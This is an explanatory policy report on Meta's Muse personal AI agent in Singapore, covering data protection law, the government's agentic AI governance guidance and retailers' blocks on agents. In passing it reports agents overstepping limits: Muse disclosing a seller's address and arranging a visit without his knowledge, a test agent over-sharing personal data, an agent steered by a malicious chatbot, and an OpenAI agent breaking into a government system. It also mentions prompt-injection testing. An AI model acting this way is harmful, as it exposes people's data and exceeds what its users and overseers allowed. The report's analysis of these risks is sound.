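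The Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC), which enforces the Act, does not appear to have commented publicly on Muse. The numbered sections cited here are rules in the Act, but any conclusion about Muse is an interpretation that the PDPC or a court could reject.

### The regulator and its guidance

Singapore's *Personal Data Protection Act 2012* covers foreign companies, so Meta cannot avoid it by running Muse from America. The Act's definition of an "organisation" includes companies formed abroad with no office in Singapore (Singapore Statutes Online). According to the law firm DLA Piper's guide, *Data Protection in Singapore*, the Act applies to any organisation that collects, uses or discloses personal data in Singapore.

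Section 5 of the PDPA makes IMDA the PDPC, so one agency both publishes Singapore's AI frameworks and enforces its data protection law. On 6 November, nine days after the launch, IMDA and two other agencies advised the public on using personal AI agents. They warned that many agents can build profiles of users and their contacts (Lee, 2026, *Singapore authorities urge strict limits on AI agent autonomy*). They told users to check how long a provider keeps their information and whether it trains models on it. The agencies did not assess whether Meta complies with the PDPA.

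Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) was more direct, naming Muse in its *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026) on 24 November. Before the launch, it had told Meta that users and the wider public must be able to understand and control how Muse uses their data. Meta also agreed to a voluntary monitoring and reporting scheme. The PDPC may have had similar talks with Meta in private, but there is no public sign of them.

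The PDPC has issued two sets of guidelines on AI. The *Advisory Guidelines on Use of Personal Data in AI* (2024) cover systems that make recommendations or decisions. Data Protection Report (2024), a law blog, noted that they do not discuss generative AI. The PDPC issued guidelines on generative AI on 20 July 2026, about three months before Muse launched in Singapore. Meta and Singapore Airlines were among the 40 organisations that gave feedback on them, according to IDM's *Singapore Clarifies When AI Can Scrape Personal Data*.

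The guidelines are advisory, but the law firm Rajah & Tann Asia (2026) expects them to play a key role in deciding whether an organisation has broken the Act.

### A user connects her Gmail

Under section 13, an organisation needs a person's consent to collect, use or disclose her personal data, unless the law provides an exception. Consent is valid only if the organisation has told her its purposes, which section 20 requires it to do on or before collecting the data. It must tell her about any new purpose before using the data for it.

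When a user connects Gmail, Meta has to tell her that Muse will read her email and for what purposes. If the terms and the screen where she connects Gmail do this clearly, her consent is probably valid for errands such as finding a cheaper flight. It would not cover a purpose that Meta left out.

A person can consent without clicking "I agree". Section 15 of the PDPA treats her as consenting when she voluntarily provides data for a purpose and it is reasonable that she would. It also lets a company pass on her data when this is reasonably necessary to perform its contract with her. A user who gives Muse her passport number to book a flight has probably consented to Muse sending it to the airline. Meta's approval prompt is a safeguard that the PDPA does not specifically require.

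The Act also limits how far a company can rely on consent. Under section 14, a company may not require users of a service to consent to more than it reasonably needs to provide that service, and consent obtained by misleading someone is invalid. Section 18 allows only purposes that a reasonable person would consider appropriate, even if the user has agreed to more.

Using a delivery address to send a parcel easily passes that test. It is less clear that the test is met when Muse draws a conclusion about a user's health from her email and saves it without being asked. Meta could argue that people want a personal agent to know them well. That argument would be stronger if Meta had told her plainly that Muse draws such conclusions, and weaker if she had connected her inbox only to find a flight.

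Section 16 lets her withdraw consent at any time with reasonable notice. Meta must then tell her the likely consequences and stop collecting and using the data, unless an exception applies. Disconnecting Gmail in the app should count as notice, at least for future emails. If she also wants Muse to stop using what it has already learned from past emails, she should say so explicitly.

Section 25 governs the deletion of personal data, which is a separate duty from stopping its use. It sets no fixed period, but an organisation must delete the data, or remove the link to the person, once the data no longer serves its original purpose and the organisation no longer needs it for legal or business reasons. Meta would have little reason to keep expired fare offers in Muse's records, but a user's preference for morning flights could remain useful for as long as they have an account.

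### A friend's address in the inbox

Suppose a user asks Muse to send a friend a birthday present, and Muse finds the friend's address in an old email. The friend has never used Muse or agreed to Meta's terms.

The user has not breached the PDPA, because section 4 exempts "any individual acting in a personal or domestic capacity" from the Act's main duties, and sending a present is clearly personal. The exemption would not cover a self-employed property agent who used Muse to sort her clients' emails, because the Act can treat an individual running a business as an organisation. If an employee connects a work inbox as part of her job, the duties fall on her employer.

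This exemption does not protect Meta, which is running a business. But Meta can probably rely on a separate exception in section 17, which allows organisations to handle data without consent in circumstances listed in the Act's schedules. One of these is where an individual provides another person's data so that an organisation can perform a service for that individual's personal or domestic purposes.

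The birthday present fits the exception well. The exception probably also covers remembering that the friend eats halal food, if the user wants help planning dinners. It is less clear whether someone who connects an inbox has "provided" every fact about every person in it for such a service. Meta's case for relying on the exception gets weaker the more Muse reads beyond what an errand needs.

If the exception applies, Meta does not have to notify the friend, because section 20 does not require notice when an organisation lawfully acts without consent, so non-users may never learn that Muse has their data. However, section 17 limits later uses to purposes consistent with the original one, unless another exception applies. Meta could not use the friend's address to build an advertising profile just because it had lawfully used the address to deliver a present.

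Meta might go further and argue that it only processes the friend's data for the user. The Act calls such a company a "data intermediary" and exempts it from most duties, including consent, when it works for another organisation under a written contract. Since the Act's definition of "organisation" includes individuals, Meta could claim that the user is the organisation and its terms of service are the contract. The user would then be exempt as a private person and Meta as an intermediary, so neither would need the friend's consent.

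A regulator would have good reason to resist the argument that Meta is an intermediary. An intermediary acts for someone else's purposes, whereas Meta designs Muse's memory, chooses the model and decides whether to train on what people type. The argument might work for a single errand the user ordered, but it fails for anything Meta does for itself.

The PDPA allows organisations to use publicly available data without consent, but a social media post that only approved followers can see is probably not public. The PDPC considers, among other factors, whether a barrier leaves the data open to the public at large or only to a specific group, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *PDPC issues Advisory Guidelines on Use of Personal Data in Generative AI* (2026). If Muse reads a friend's private posts through the user's Instagram account, Meta would be safer relying on the exception for personal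 services than on the one for publicly available data. An organisation that treats arguably private data as public must record its reasoning in writing, and the PDPC can ask to see it.

### Training a model on users' conversations

Whether the law allows Meta to train its models on conversations unless users opt out depends partly on the legal basis Meta relies on. Meta does not appear to have named one for Singapore.

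The July guidelines tell organisations to check first whether deemed consent or an exception applies, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026). If neither does, they need consent, and a general statement about "new product development" is not enough for large-scale training. They have to give people what the PDPC calls an AI-Specific Notification, which should let them understand which of their data the organisation will use, how it will train the model, and what the model does. The PDPC also encourages organisations to explain how to refuse or withdraw consent.

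Under the final guidelines, a company needs the notice only when it relies on consent. It can put the notice in its privacy policy or terms of service, or show it inside the product. Some coverage made the requirement sound stricter, including *Singapore proposes mandatory notification when firms use personal data for AI training* (Lee, 2026), which described the draft guidelines.

An opt-out can be lawful, since the PDPC gives an easily accessible one as an example of how people might refuse. Meta could rely on section 15A, which treats silence as consent if the company has told people about the new use and given them reasonable time to object. To do so, it must first assess the use and conclude that it is not likely to have an adverse effect on them. Meta could reach that conclusion more easily about restaurant searches than about a chat in which Muse summarises a doctor's letter. A setting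 that few users know exists would also be weak evidence that Meta took reasonable steps to tell them about the new use.

Meta's other option is the business improvement exception, which lets a company use personal data without consent to improve its products or develop new ones. According to PDPC's *PDPA's Framework for the Collection, Use and Disclosure of Personal Data* (2021), the exception covers use within an organisation and sharing within a corporate group. It applies only if the company cannot reasonably achieve its purpose without data that identifies people and a reasonable person would consider the use appropriate.

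Meta may find it hard to justify training on identifiable data, because engineers can often remove names and addresses from a conversation and still use it to teach a model how to cancel a restaurant booking. The PDPA no longer applies to a conversation once it is fully anonymised, but if Meta leaves the names in, it has to explain why the training needs them. Meta can argue that free text is hard to anonymise, but that difficulty also makes the training riskier for the people in the text.

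The exception therefore probably covers some narrow uses, such as studying failed bookings to find out why Muse got stuck. It is a weaker basis for training a general model that Meta also offers to outside developers, and clear notice and consent would be safer there. *Singapore's PDPC issues new advisory guidance on use of personal data* (2026), by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, adds that a company needs fresh consent if training departs so materially from the original purpose that a reasonable person would not consider it appropriate.

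Meta must not require people to let it train on their data as a condition of using Muse, except as far as providing the service reasonably requires it. The opt-out helps Meta comply if Muse works equally well for people who opt out.

The user can agree to training on her own data, but she can't agree on her friend's behalf. If his name and medical news appear in her chat, Meta needs an exception to the consent requirement that covers him too, or has to remove what identifies him before training.

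### Who is responsible inside Shopee or Singapore Airlines?

The July guidelines define three roles for the companies behind a generative AI service. A model provider develops the model, a system provider builds a product around it, and a system deployer uses that product or enables others to use it. The deployer is primarily responsible for complying with the PDPA, and the PDPC expects deployers to review their safeguards regularly, especially for AI agents.

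Meta appears to hold all three roles for Muse, because it makes the model, builds the agent and offers it to the public under its own name. A company that holds several roles must meet the duties of each. Meta therefore cannot pass its responsibility to a separate supplier, as a shop that bought a chatbot might try to do.

When Muse acts inside a partner's service, Meta and the partner are probably each responsible for their own copy of the data. Under section 11, an organisation is responsible for personal data "in its possession or under its control". If Muse uses a connector to look through a user's Shopee orders, Shopee remains responsible for the order history on its systems and for checking that the user has authorised Muse to see it. Meta becomes responsible for whatever Muse copies to the user's virtual machine.

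A Singapore Airlines booking would work in much the same way. The airline is responsible for the passenger record it creates, and Meta is responsible for the passport details Muse holds and for sending the right ones. The airline has the same duty to protect the record if Muse books through the airline's website instead of a connector, though it may not know that an agent filled in the form.

Meta would be a data intermediary for a partner only if it processed data for that partner's purposes under a written contract. This could happen if, for example, Shopee hired Meta to run a shopping assistant for Shopee's customers. Shopee would then be as responsible for Meta's processing as if it had processed the data itself. Meta would still have to secure the data, delete it when it was no longer needed, and tell Shopee about a breach. Meta's contracts with its Singapore partners are not public,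 and they could change this division of responsibility.

### Seeing and correcting what Meta holds

Under section 21, anyone can ask an organisation for the personal data it has about them and for an account of how it has used or disclosed that data in the past year. The organisation must answer "as soon as reasonably possible". This right covers both users and their friends who never signed up.

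A user can ask Meta for her chats, memory files and connected data. The Act generally lets her receive data she provided or created by using the service, even if it mentions other people. Asking Meta is more dependable than asking Muse what it remembers, because Meta has a legal duty to answer properly.

The friend's request is much harder to fulfil. Meta would have to search other people's virtual machines for his name, which its policy against looking inside them presumably discourages. It must also withhold anything that would reveal personal data about someone else. A note that he is coming to dinner at the user's home on Friday is about both him and the user, so Meta might have to remove most of it.

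By giving the user more privacy, the promised Muse Confidential VM could make it even harder for her friend to find out what Muse has recorded about him. If only the user holds the key, Meta could argue that the data is no longer under its control and that it cannot answer anyone's request. The PDPC might disagree, because the encrypted files would still be on Meta's servers.

Section 22 gives people a right to have errors in their personal data corrected. The Act counts information about an identifiable person as personal data "whether true or not", so a false entry in Muse's memory that someone is pregnant qualifies. The right has exceptions, including one for opinions, and Meta might argue that some of Muse's conclusions fall under them. If Meta refuses a correction, it normally has to record the requested change next to the data.

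The PDPC recognises that removing a fact from a trained model is hard, but it does not accept technical difficulty as an excuse for ignoring such requests. Rahmat Lim & Partners say granting a request would be reasonable, for example, when the data is in a database that the model consults when answering. Muse's memory files work in a similar way, so Meta should usually be able to correct them. When the data was used to train a model, the PDPC encourages companies to remove it before the next training run and filter the model's output until then.

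A user cannot yet require Meta to transfer her Muse data directly to a rival agent. Parliament included a data portability duty in amendments passed in 2020, but it does not appear to be in force. The current version of the Act mentions Part 6B, where the duty belongs, but its text goes straight from Part 6A to Part 7. For now, a user who wants to switch agents has to request a copy of her data and move it herself.

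### Security and servers abroad

Section 24 requires "reasonable security arrangements" against unauthorised access, copying and similar risks. A successful attack does not by itself prove that a company broke this rule. The PDPC would probably judge the flaws that outsiders found in Muse by whether Meta tested for them, how much damage one flaw could do and how quickly Meta responded. Separate virtual machines and a public bug bounty would count in Meta's favour. If Muse had already been available in Singapore when shared links exposed private documents, the twelve days Meta took to suspend those links would not have helped its case.

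Meta does not appear to have disclosed where it hosts the virtual machines of users in Singapore. It has a data centre in the country, so it could host them locally. Even if it does, parts of a user's email might leave Singapore, because the language model runs separately from the virtual machine.

Section 26 of the PDPA allows an organisation to transfer data out of Singapore if the data will receive protection comparable to the Act's. Companies usually arrange this through contracts or binding rules within their corporate group. If Meta's American parent collects the data directly, the Act's other duties already apply to that company.

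Some errands require sending data abroad. If a user asks Muse to book a hotel room in Tokyo, the hotel needs the guest's name, and she can hardly object to Muse providing it. Meta has a weaker case for sending the rest of her inbox overseas for purposes unrelated to the booking.

### When must Meta report a breach?

An organisation must notify the PDPC of a breach that causes or is likely to cause significant harm to someone, or that is of significant scale. The threshold for scale is 500 people, according to Tech Jack Solutions, a compliance website. The regulations also list kinds of data whose exposure automatically counts as significant harm.

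A company that suspects a breach has up to 30 calendar days to assess it, according to the business guide *Data Breach Notification Obligation*. Once it concludes that the breach is notifiable, section 26D gives it at most three more calendar days to tell the PDPC. If Meta first suspected a breach on 1 March and concluded on 31 March that it was notifiable, it would have until 3 April to tell the PDPC. An assessment that takes longer than it reasonably should is a violation even if it finishes within 30 days.

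An attacker who took over a single Muse user's virtual machine could cause a breach of significant scale. The Act counts everyone whose data the breach affects towards the 500-person threshold, not just account holders, and a busy inbox can contain names, addresses and messages from more than 500 people.

Meta has to notify people affected by a data breach only if the breach is likely to cause them significant harm, and not if it has acted in time to make that harm unlikely. It probably should notify someone whose passport scan leaked, but might not have to notify a friend whose address leaked along with hundreds of others.

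A security flaw that nobody has used to reach anyone's data is not a breach, so NebuSec's takeover of a Muse machine in its laboratory would not have required a report. The Act also does not require a report of unauthorised access that stays entirely within an organisation. If a Meta employee broke company policy and read a user's emails without passing them on, Meta would not have to report it, although the PDPC could still investigate whether Meta's security was adequate.

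### Fines and other penalties

The PDPC can fine an organisation that breaks the main data protection rules intentionally or negligently. Under section 48J, the maximum is 10% of annual turnover in Singapore if that turnover exceeds S$10 million, and S$1 million otherwise. The 10% limit has applied since October 2022.

The limit depends on local turnover, which restricts how much Singapore can fine a global company. A fine could match the US$5 billion penalty that Facebook received in America in 2019 only if the organisation's Singapore turnover were at least US$50 billion, which is most of what Meta now earns worldwide in a quarter. The PDPC must also consider how serious the violation was, whether the company profited from it, and what it did to limit the harm.

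The PDPC's other powers may matter more to Meta. Under section 48I, it can order a company to stop using unlawfully collected data and to destroy that data. This could include an order to stop training on Singapore users' conversations. The PDPC can also accept a company's written undertaking to change its practices. Such an undertaking could create something like the British monitoring scheme, but the PDPC must first have reasonable grounds to believe that the company has broken the Act or is likely to.

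## What do Singapore's AI governance guidelines ask of an agent like Muse?

Singapore's voluntary guidelines recommend that companies limit what an agent can do, get a person's approval for serious or irreversible actions, test the agent, and tell users what it can do. Meta's published design for Muse follows much of this advice, but outsiders cannot check the parts that depend on Meta's internal testing and monitoring.

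### Who the guidelines are for

Singapore has no general AI law. In October 2025 the Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI, 2025) told Parliament that broad laws such as the PDPA and the Workplace Fairness Act already cover many AI risks, alongside sector guidelines for healthcare, finance and law. The ministry said existing rules also apply to agents.

Singapore still appeared to be taking this approach in early December 2026. On 6 October Josephine Teo, the minister, said that the country was still studying stronger safeguards for high-risk uses of AI, according to AsiaOne's *Cannot wait for others to tell us* (2026). There is no public sign that binding rules for consumer agents have followed.

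The main guidelines are in IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), which Teo launched in Davos on 22 January. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as a guide for enterprises. IMDA published version 1.5 in May, after feedback from more than 60 companies, and updated it in June.

The framework is for organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them. Meta both builds and deploys Muse. The government also hoped to show international providers what to abide by when serving clients in Singapore, according to The Star's *Singapore launches framework to safeguard against rogue AI agents* (2026).

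The framework still doesn't fully fit a consumer product. It describes two kinds of user: people who deal with a company's agent, such as a customer-service bot, and employees who use agents in their work. A Muse user is closer to the employee, because the agent acts for her, but she has no employer to train her, choose safe settings or review what she approves.

### Limiting risk before release

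IMDA asks companies to assess, before deploying an agent, how much harm it could do and how likely that harm is. The harm can be greater if the agent sees sensitive data, remembers it between sessions, or takes actions that are hard to reverse. Mistakes are more likely if it plans its own steps or visits websites that outsiders control. Muse does all of these things.

One of IMDA's examples is Dayos, a business software company that sorted its internal IT requests by severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review them. Its agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer checks a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent proposes a fix that an engineer must approve, and it is not allowed to handle the riskiest 10%.

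Muse has rough equivalents of the first two groups, since Sentinel lets some requests through and refers others to the user. Sentinel can also deny a request, but outsiders cannot easily tell which errands, if any, Meta forbids even when the user wants them done. A list of forbidden errands would protect people who approve something they do not understand.

The framework favors enforcing limits with ordinary software over relying on a model to follow instructions. Meta does well here because Muse never receives real logins and cannot rewrite Sentinel's policies.

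Muse fits less well with the advice to give an agent only the access its task requires, for a limited time. If a user connects her inbox to find one flight, it stays connected until she changes the setting. A company can define an agent's job narrowly, but a personal agent handles whatever tasks its user requests, which makes its access harder to limit in advance.

IMDA's case study of OpenClaw, the open-source personal assistant, has the most direct advice for a product like Muse. IMDA warns against creating a single "all-powerful" agent with unrestricted access, and recommends several agents with narrow roles. It also advises against leaving the agent unsupervised for long periods. Muse can have access to most of a person's online life, and Meta promotes its ability to work while the app is closed. However, OpenClaw launched with few security controls, so IMDA's advice about it is not an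 assessment of Muse.

After taking precautions, a company has to decide whether the remaining risk is tolerable. Meta decided it was, and its vice-president Vishal Shah said Muse had met the company's minimum requirements. Meta does not appear to have published those requirements, so outsiders cannot judge how demanding they were.

### Keeping people accountable

The framework holds organisations and the people overseeing agents accountable for what the agents do. It recommends human approval for four kinds of action:

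- those with high stakes, such as editing sensitive data;
- those that are irreversible, such as making a payment or sending a message;
- those that are unusual, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as normal;
- those the user has singled out, such as purchases above a certain amount.

Meta's rules on purchases and emails cover the most obvious cases, but unusual actions may need a different kind of prompt. For the double hotel booking in Santa Monica, a warning that the user might already have a room for those nights would have been much more useful than an ordinary request to approve a payment.

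IMDA also describes how CodeBuddy, a programming agent from the Chinese technology company Tencent, handles standing permissions. Permission to edit files lasts for one session. If a command looks suspicious, the agent can require fresh approval even when the user has already allowed commands of that type.

A similar rule could have prevented the failed keyboard sale in Toronto by making Muse ask before it sent the seller's address. Such a rule would help more than the clearer permission prompt Meta reportedly plans, because it would work even for sellers who do not read the prompt closely.

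### Do people read what they approve?

An approval prompt protects users only if they read it. The framework warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system too much, especially when it has worked well before. An agent that improves may therefore get less scrutiny, and people also tire of frequent alerts.

Research on older software suggests that many people ignore or misunderstand permission requests. In *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt and colleagues found that only 17% of participants paid attention to permissions when installing an app. Only 3% of those surveyed online correctly answered all three questions about what the permissions meant. Muse asks about a particular action just before taking it, which is easier to understand than a list shown at installation.

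The design of a warning can greatly affect whether people heed it. Akhawe and Felt studied more than 25 million browser warnings in *Alice in Warningland* (2013). Chrome users clicked through about 70% of warnings that a connection might not be secure, while Firefox users clicked through only 33% of the equivalent warnings. The two browsers' users may have differed in other ways, but the result is evidence that people don't ignore every warning.

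Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its programming agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of permission prompts, which is the closest figure for AI agents. That number alone does not show carelessness, because if 95% of an agent's proposals are good, a user who reads every one should approve about 95%. A user who reads none might approve 100%. To find out whether people are paying attention, researchers would have to plant errors, such as a flight on the wrong date, and count how many people notice.

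IMDA recommends that companies track how often people reject or change an agent's proposals and how long they take to respond. Very few rejections, or very fast responses, may mean people are approving proposals without reading them. Meta could presumably collect both figures for Muse, but it does not appear to have published either.

Asking for approval less often can also help. The Government Technology Agency (GovTech), which builds Singapore's digital public services, reduced the burden on its programmers by letting coding agents run some commands in a restricted environment without asking. Muse can similarly write and run programs in its sealed compartment without asking about each one. When an agent must ask, IMDA wants the request to be short and to make the risk clear.

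### Technical controls and testing

The framework asks companies to test an agent's entire workflow, since an agent can reach the right result in an unsafe way. Testers should check that the agent uses the right tools in the right order and stops for approval when it should. They should repeat the tests, because the same request can produce different behaviour each time.

Sheasha says Meta's staff have used Muse since early 2026. Together with the simulated attacks and the private bug bounty, this is substantial testing. But Meta does not appear to have published how often Muse completes a booking correctly or resists a prompt injection.

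IMDA also recommends releasing agents gradually. GovTech first gave its coding agents only to its own employees, for low-risk systems and without connections to external tools. Meta released Muse to its staff first and then added countries one at a time, but millions of people set it up within weeks of the American launch. A flaw that appeared only in public use could have affected many of them before Meta found it.

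Under the framework, major changes to an agent, including a new model, may call for a full review. If Muse switched to the Muse Wonder model before the Singapore launch, Meta should have tested the agent again. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the earlier testing Meta repeated.

The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (CSA) gives more detailed security advice in its Addendum on Securing Agentic AI, which it finalised on 17 June 2026. The addendum is for system owners and is "not mandatory, prescriptive or exhaustive", according to Rajah & Tann's *CSA Releases Addendum on Securing Agentic AI*. The law firm still considers it a useful reference point for companies assessing their risks.

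When it released the draft, CSA (2025) said companies should map an agent's workflow to find where an attacker could exploit it. IMDA recommends the addendum for a related method, taint tracing, which follows untrusted data through a system. For Muse, a tester might start with a false sentence in a hotel review and check whether it could reach Muse's memory, a later search and finally a purchase. Sentinel tracks private data rather than untrusted data. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *CSA publishes addendum to guidelines and companion guide on securing AI systems* notes that the addendum's worked examples are coding assistants, client onboarding and fraud detection. Meta would have to adapt them to a consumer's errands.

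Three government agencies, CSA, GovTech and IMDA, worked with Google to test agents that operate a computer through its screen, as Muse does in its browser. When an agent helped someone apply for social assistance, it included irrelevant personal details "in a significant number of cases". In its recorded reasoning, it sometimes treated the details as relevant, or treated everything it had been given as required. In another test, a malicious chatbot sometimes got an agent to open arbitrary web addresses.

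These results do not cover Muse, and IMDA's summary gives no percentages. Based on them, Meta could test whether Muse gives a restaurant or travel site more of the user's information than the booking form needs. An approval prompt might not reveal this unless it listed every detail Muse would share.

On 14 October, two weeks before Muse reached Singapore, IMDA released a starter kit for testing agents. It also announced the first five firms in a new accreditation programme for AI testers, according to AsiaOne's *No single safeguard is sufficient* (2026). To show why testing is needed, IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, described an agent that had given a Marketplace seller's address to a buyer and arranged a visit without the seller's knowledge. AsiaOne does not name the agent, but the details match the Toronto case, so IMDA probably knew about Muse's best-known failure before the launch.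 There is no public sign that the government or an accredited firm has tested Muse.

### What the user has to do

The framework's fourth area covers the user's responsibility. Companies should tell users what the agent can do, what data it can see, what they must check themselves, and which person to contact if something goes wrong. Meta tells users during registration to review Muse's work and lets them choose what to connect. It is less clear how easily an ordinary user can reach a person at Meta. A Meta executive contacted the Toronto seller, but only after his complaint attracted attention.

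Two government advisories are aimed more directly at consumers. CSA's 28 May warning about OpenClaw was for individuals as well as organisations, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyber Security Agency published advisory on cybersecurity risks of OpenClaw* (2026). On 6 November, CSA, GovTech and IMDA issued a joint advisory on personal agents generally, and AsiaOne's *Thinking of using a personal AI agent?* (2026) includes Muse among its examples.

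The November advisory recommends starting with less sensitive material, such as a secondary email account, and not connecting banking, government or healthcare accounts. Lee reports that it also warns about one-time passwords, the codes that banks and other services send to confirm a login. An agent that can read an inbox that receives these codes may be able to read them, so users could have them sent to a separate account.

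The agencies recommend that users approve actions one at a time rather than choose "always allow". They also warn users not to rely only on instructions typed in the chat, because agents may not follow them consistently. The Toronto seller gave Muse such an instruction after the failed sale. Under the advisory, he should also have changed Muse's permission.

The advisory says that if something goes wrong, users should stop the agent, disconnect the affected accounts and look for changes they did not make, including new email forwarding rules. Such a rule could keep sending messages to an attacker after the user has disconnected Muse. The advisory also tells users to save the activity records before deleting suspicious memories. These records could help them prove what happened.

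The agencies suggest monitoring an agent while it browses, but people want Muse to save them time, and it saves little if they have to watch it search for flights. It makes more sense to let Muse search alone and supervise it when it books or pays.

The advisory also says users remain responsible for their agents' actions and may be liable, depending on the circumstances and the law. That is a lot of responsibility for someone who cannot inspect the agent's model, tests or security.

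### Should the rules be binding?

In May, Sylvia Lim, an opposition MP, asked what would turn the framework into enforceable standards for high-risk sectors. MDDI (2026) replied that uses of agents and the safeguards for them were still evolving and that it would keep monitoring them with sector regulators, but it did not say what would lead to enforceable standards. In August, Cai Yinzhou, an MP from the governing party, asked what standard of care applies to companies deploying agents that act without human review, and whether requirements would become mandatory. MDDI (2026) referred him to the framework and to an earlier reply on high-risk AI.

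The government's case for waiting is reasonable. IMDA revised its framework within four months, which Parliament could hardly do with a detailed law, and a rule written for today's approval prompts might soon be outdated. General laws such as the PDPA apply in the meantime. A company that ignored the guidelines might also find it harder to argue that it had taken reasonable care, although a regulator or court would decide that.

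In October 2025 MDDI told Parliament that it was reviewing how to adapt existing frameworks to agents' greater autonomy. Tan Kiat How, the senior minister of state, repeated this almost word for word on 7 October 2026. The government had published a good deal of guidance in between, but companies still face no penalty for not following it.

Tan was also asked whether AI developers must promptly tell the authorities about incidents. In August, OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had broken into an Australian government system, but it alerted Australia only weeks later. Tan said Singapore "certainly welcomes" companies that take responsibility, and that the government would keep reviewing its reporting rules. AsiaOne's account of his answer mentions no general duty to report. The PDPA requires reports of serious personal data breaches, but an agent can cause harm without a data breach,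 for instance by cancelling the wrong person's booking.

On 4 November, a week after the launch, Tin Pei Ling proposed in Parliament a national registry for checking an agent's identity and permissions. A restaurant could use it to confirm that a booking came from Muse and that Muse was acting for a particular customer. Ministers do not appear to have discussed Muse by name in Parliament, and this proposal was the closest they came.

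Jasmin Lau, another senior minister of state, supported the aim but did not commit to a registry, according to AsiaOne's *Who answers for AI agents?* (2026). She said the government would build on emerging industry standards and assess whether it eventually needed a registry. She also said that an agent cannot answer for people, and that there must always be someone behind it who does. IMDA is exploring with Google, Cloudflare and two other companies whether the internet's domain name system, which matches website names to computers, could also identify agents.

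A registry could show who is behind an agent, but not whether the agent is safe. For Muse, a narrow duty to publish test results and report serious incidents would probably achieve more than making the whole framework compulsory. Meta already follows much of the framework's design advice, and the largest gap is in what outsiders can verify. Singapore could ask Meta for this information without a new law, as Britain's data protection regulator did when it obtained a voluntary monitoring scheme before Muse launched there.

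## Which shops, airlines and banks let Muse in?

Amazon has blocked Muse since September, and several American financial companies refuse agents that log in with a customer's password. Walmart is preparing to give agents their own place in customers' accounts. In Singapore, eight companies have agreed to connect to Muse, though by early December only ShopBack and Agoda had confirmed working connectors. Where a business has no stated policy, Muse can generally use its website unless a security check blocks it.

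### Amazon's block

Amazon asked Meta to remove its store from Muse, and Meta declined. On the evening of Sunday 20 September, twelve days after the American launch, Amazon began blocking the agent. Bishop (2026) reported the block that night in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*, an article on the technology site GeekWire. Customers who sent Muse to the store saw a pop-up saying that "continued access by an unauthorized AI agent" broke the conditions of use they had agreed to.

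Amazon argues that an app that buys from other businesses should operate openly and respect their decision on whether to take part. Its spokesperson Lara Hendrickson compared Muse to restaurant delivery apps and websites that sell airline tickets, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). The comparison has some support in law. Since 2021, for example, California has required delivery apps to get a restaurant's agreement before taking orders for it.

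Amazon also complained that Meta had never told it Muse would enter the store, and that Muse did not identify itself as an agent while browsing. If a customer asked, Muse could open her account pages and purchase history. *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse agent from shopping on users’ behalf* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that Amazon regarded this as "an undisclosed third party moving through customer accounts". Amazon also objected that agents skip its personalised pages and so show people products that ignore their past purchases. This is hard to reconcile with its objection to account access, because an agent has to read a customer's purchase history to take it into account.

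The most serious complaint was that Muse appeared to capture and store customers' logins. Meta did not respond to reporters about the block, but it had promised at the American launch that Muse "has no visibility into people's passwords or payment methods". Koh quoted that promise in Singapore.

Amazon's and Meta's statements can both be true, because Meta stores users' passwords but hides them from the agent, although TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) describes the statements as partly contradictory. Amazon objects to any other company holding its customers' logins. That concern was reasonable, since NebuSec's researchers later reached the logins stored on a Muse user's machine.

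Meta could easily make Muse identify itself, but that alone would not end the block, because Amazon also wants to decide whether to take part. People in Singapore who order from Amazon.com will probably see the same pop-up, since Amazon's reasons don't depend on where the customer lives.

### What each side wants

Amazon could also lose advertising revenue. Brands pay it US$68.6 billion a year, nearly 10% of its revenue, to show their products prominently, according to Herrera (2026) in *Meta and Amazon discuss ending Muse shopping bot blockade*. An agent that goes straight to the cheapest suitable product skips the ads, and the agents that Allouah and colleagues tested even tended to avoid sponsored products.

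If a tenth of Amazon's sales went through agents that ignored ads, and its advertising revenue fell in proportion, Amazon would lose roughly US$7 billion a year. That share is plausible, since a 2025 Morgan Stanley report cited by Herrera estimated that agents could handle 10–20% of American online spending by 2030.

Amazon's executives also worry about losing their direct relationship with customers. A customer who opens Amazon's app to buy batteries may notice a deal on headphones, or come back the next day out of habit. If she asks Muse to buy them instead, she may not care which shop sent them.

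For the user, these are mostly reasons to want an agent. She can compare several shops without visiting them, and she avoids ads meant to make her spend more. But Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, said in October that few customers buy through outside agents because the experience is "still not great". He has an interest in saying so, but the hotel stay that Muse booked twice gives his claim some support.

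Amazon and Meta behave differently when their positions are reversed. Amazon's Buy for Me feature uses an AI agent to buy from other retailers' websites for Amazon's customers. Amazon lets those retailers opt out, which is what it asked Meta to allow, but some told The Information they thought Amazon was using bots to copy their product listings. Meta has restricted other companies' chatbots on WhatsApp, and the European Commission opened an antitrust investigation into the policy, according to *the coming fight to define the agentic web*, an essay from the American think tank AEI.

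By late November Amazon and Meta were discussing a deal. Herrera reported that the main issues were advertising and search results, and that both chief executives would probably have to approve any agreement. Jassy said that month that outside agents would have to offer a "fair exchange of value". That sounds like a negotiating position, and Amazon may well let Muse in if the terms suit it. But if the deal required Muse to show Amazon's sponsored results, Meta could no longer easily claim that Muse carries no advertising.

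### Does the user's permission count?

The main legal test so far is Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop for its user. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the American anti-hacking law that forbids accessing a computer without authorisation, and under a similar Californian law.

An older case favoured Amazon. In 2016 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, held that a platform such as Facebook could revoke an outside company's access even if users had willingly shared their logins, according to the legal commentary site Mondaq. Meta's lawyers had won that case, and Amazon now wanted to use the same rule against AI agents.

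On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order to keep Comet out while the case continued. According to the law firm Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026), she found that Amazon had not authorised Comet's access, even if the user had permitted it.

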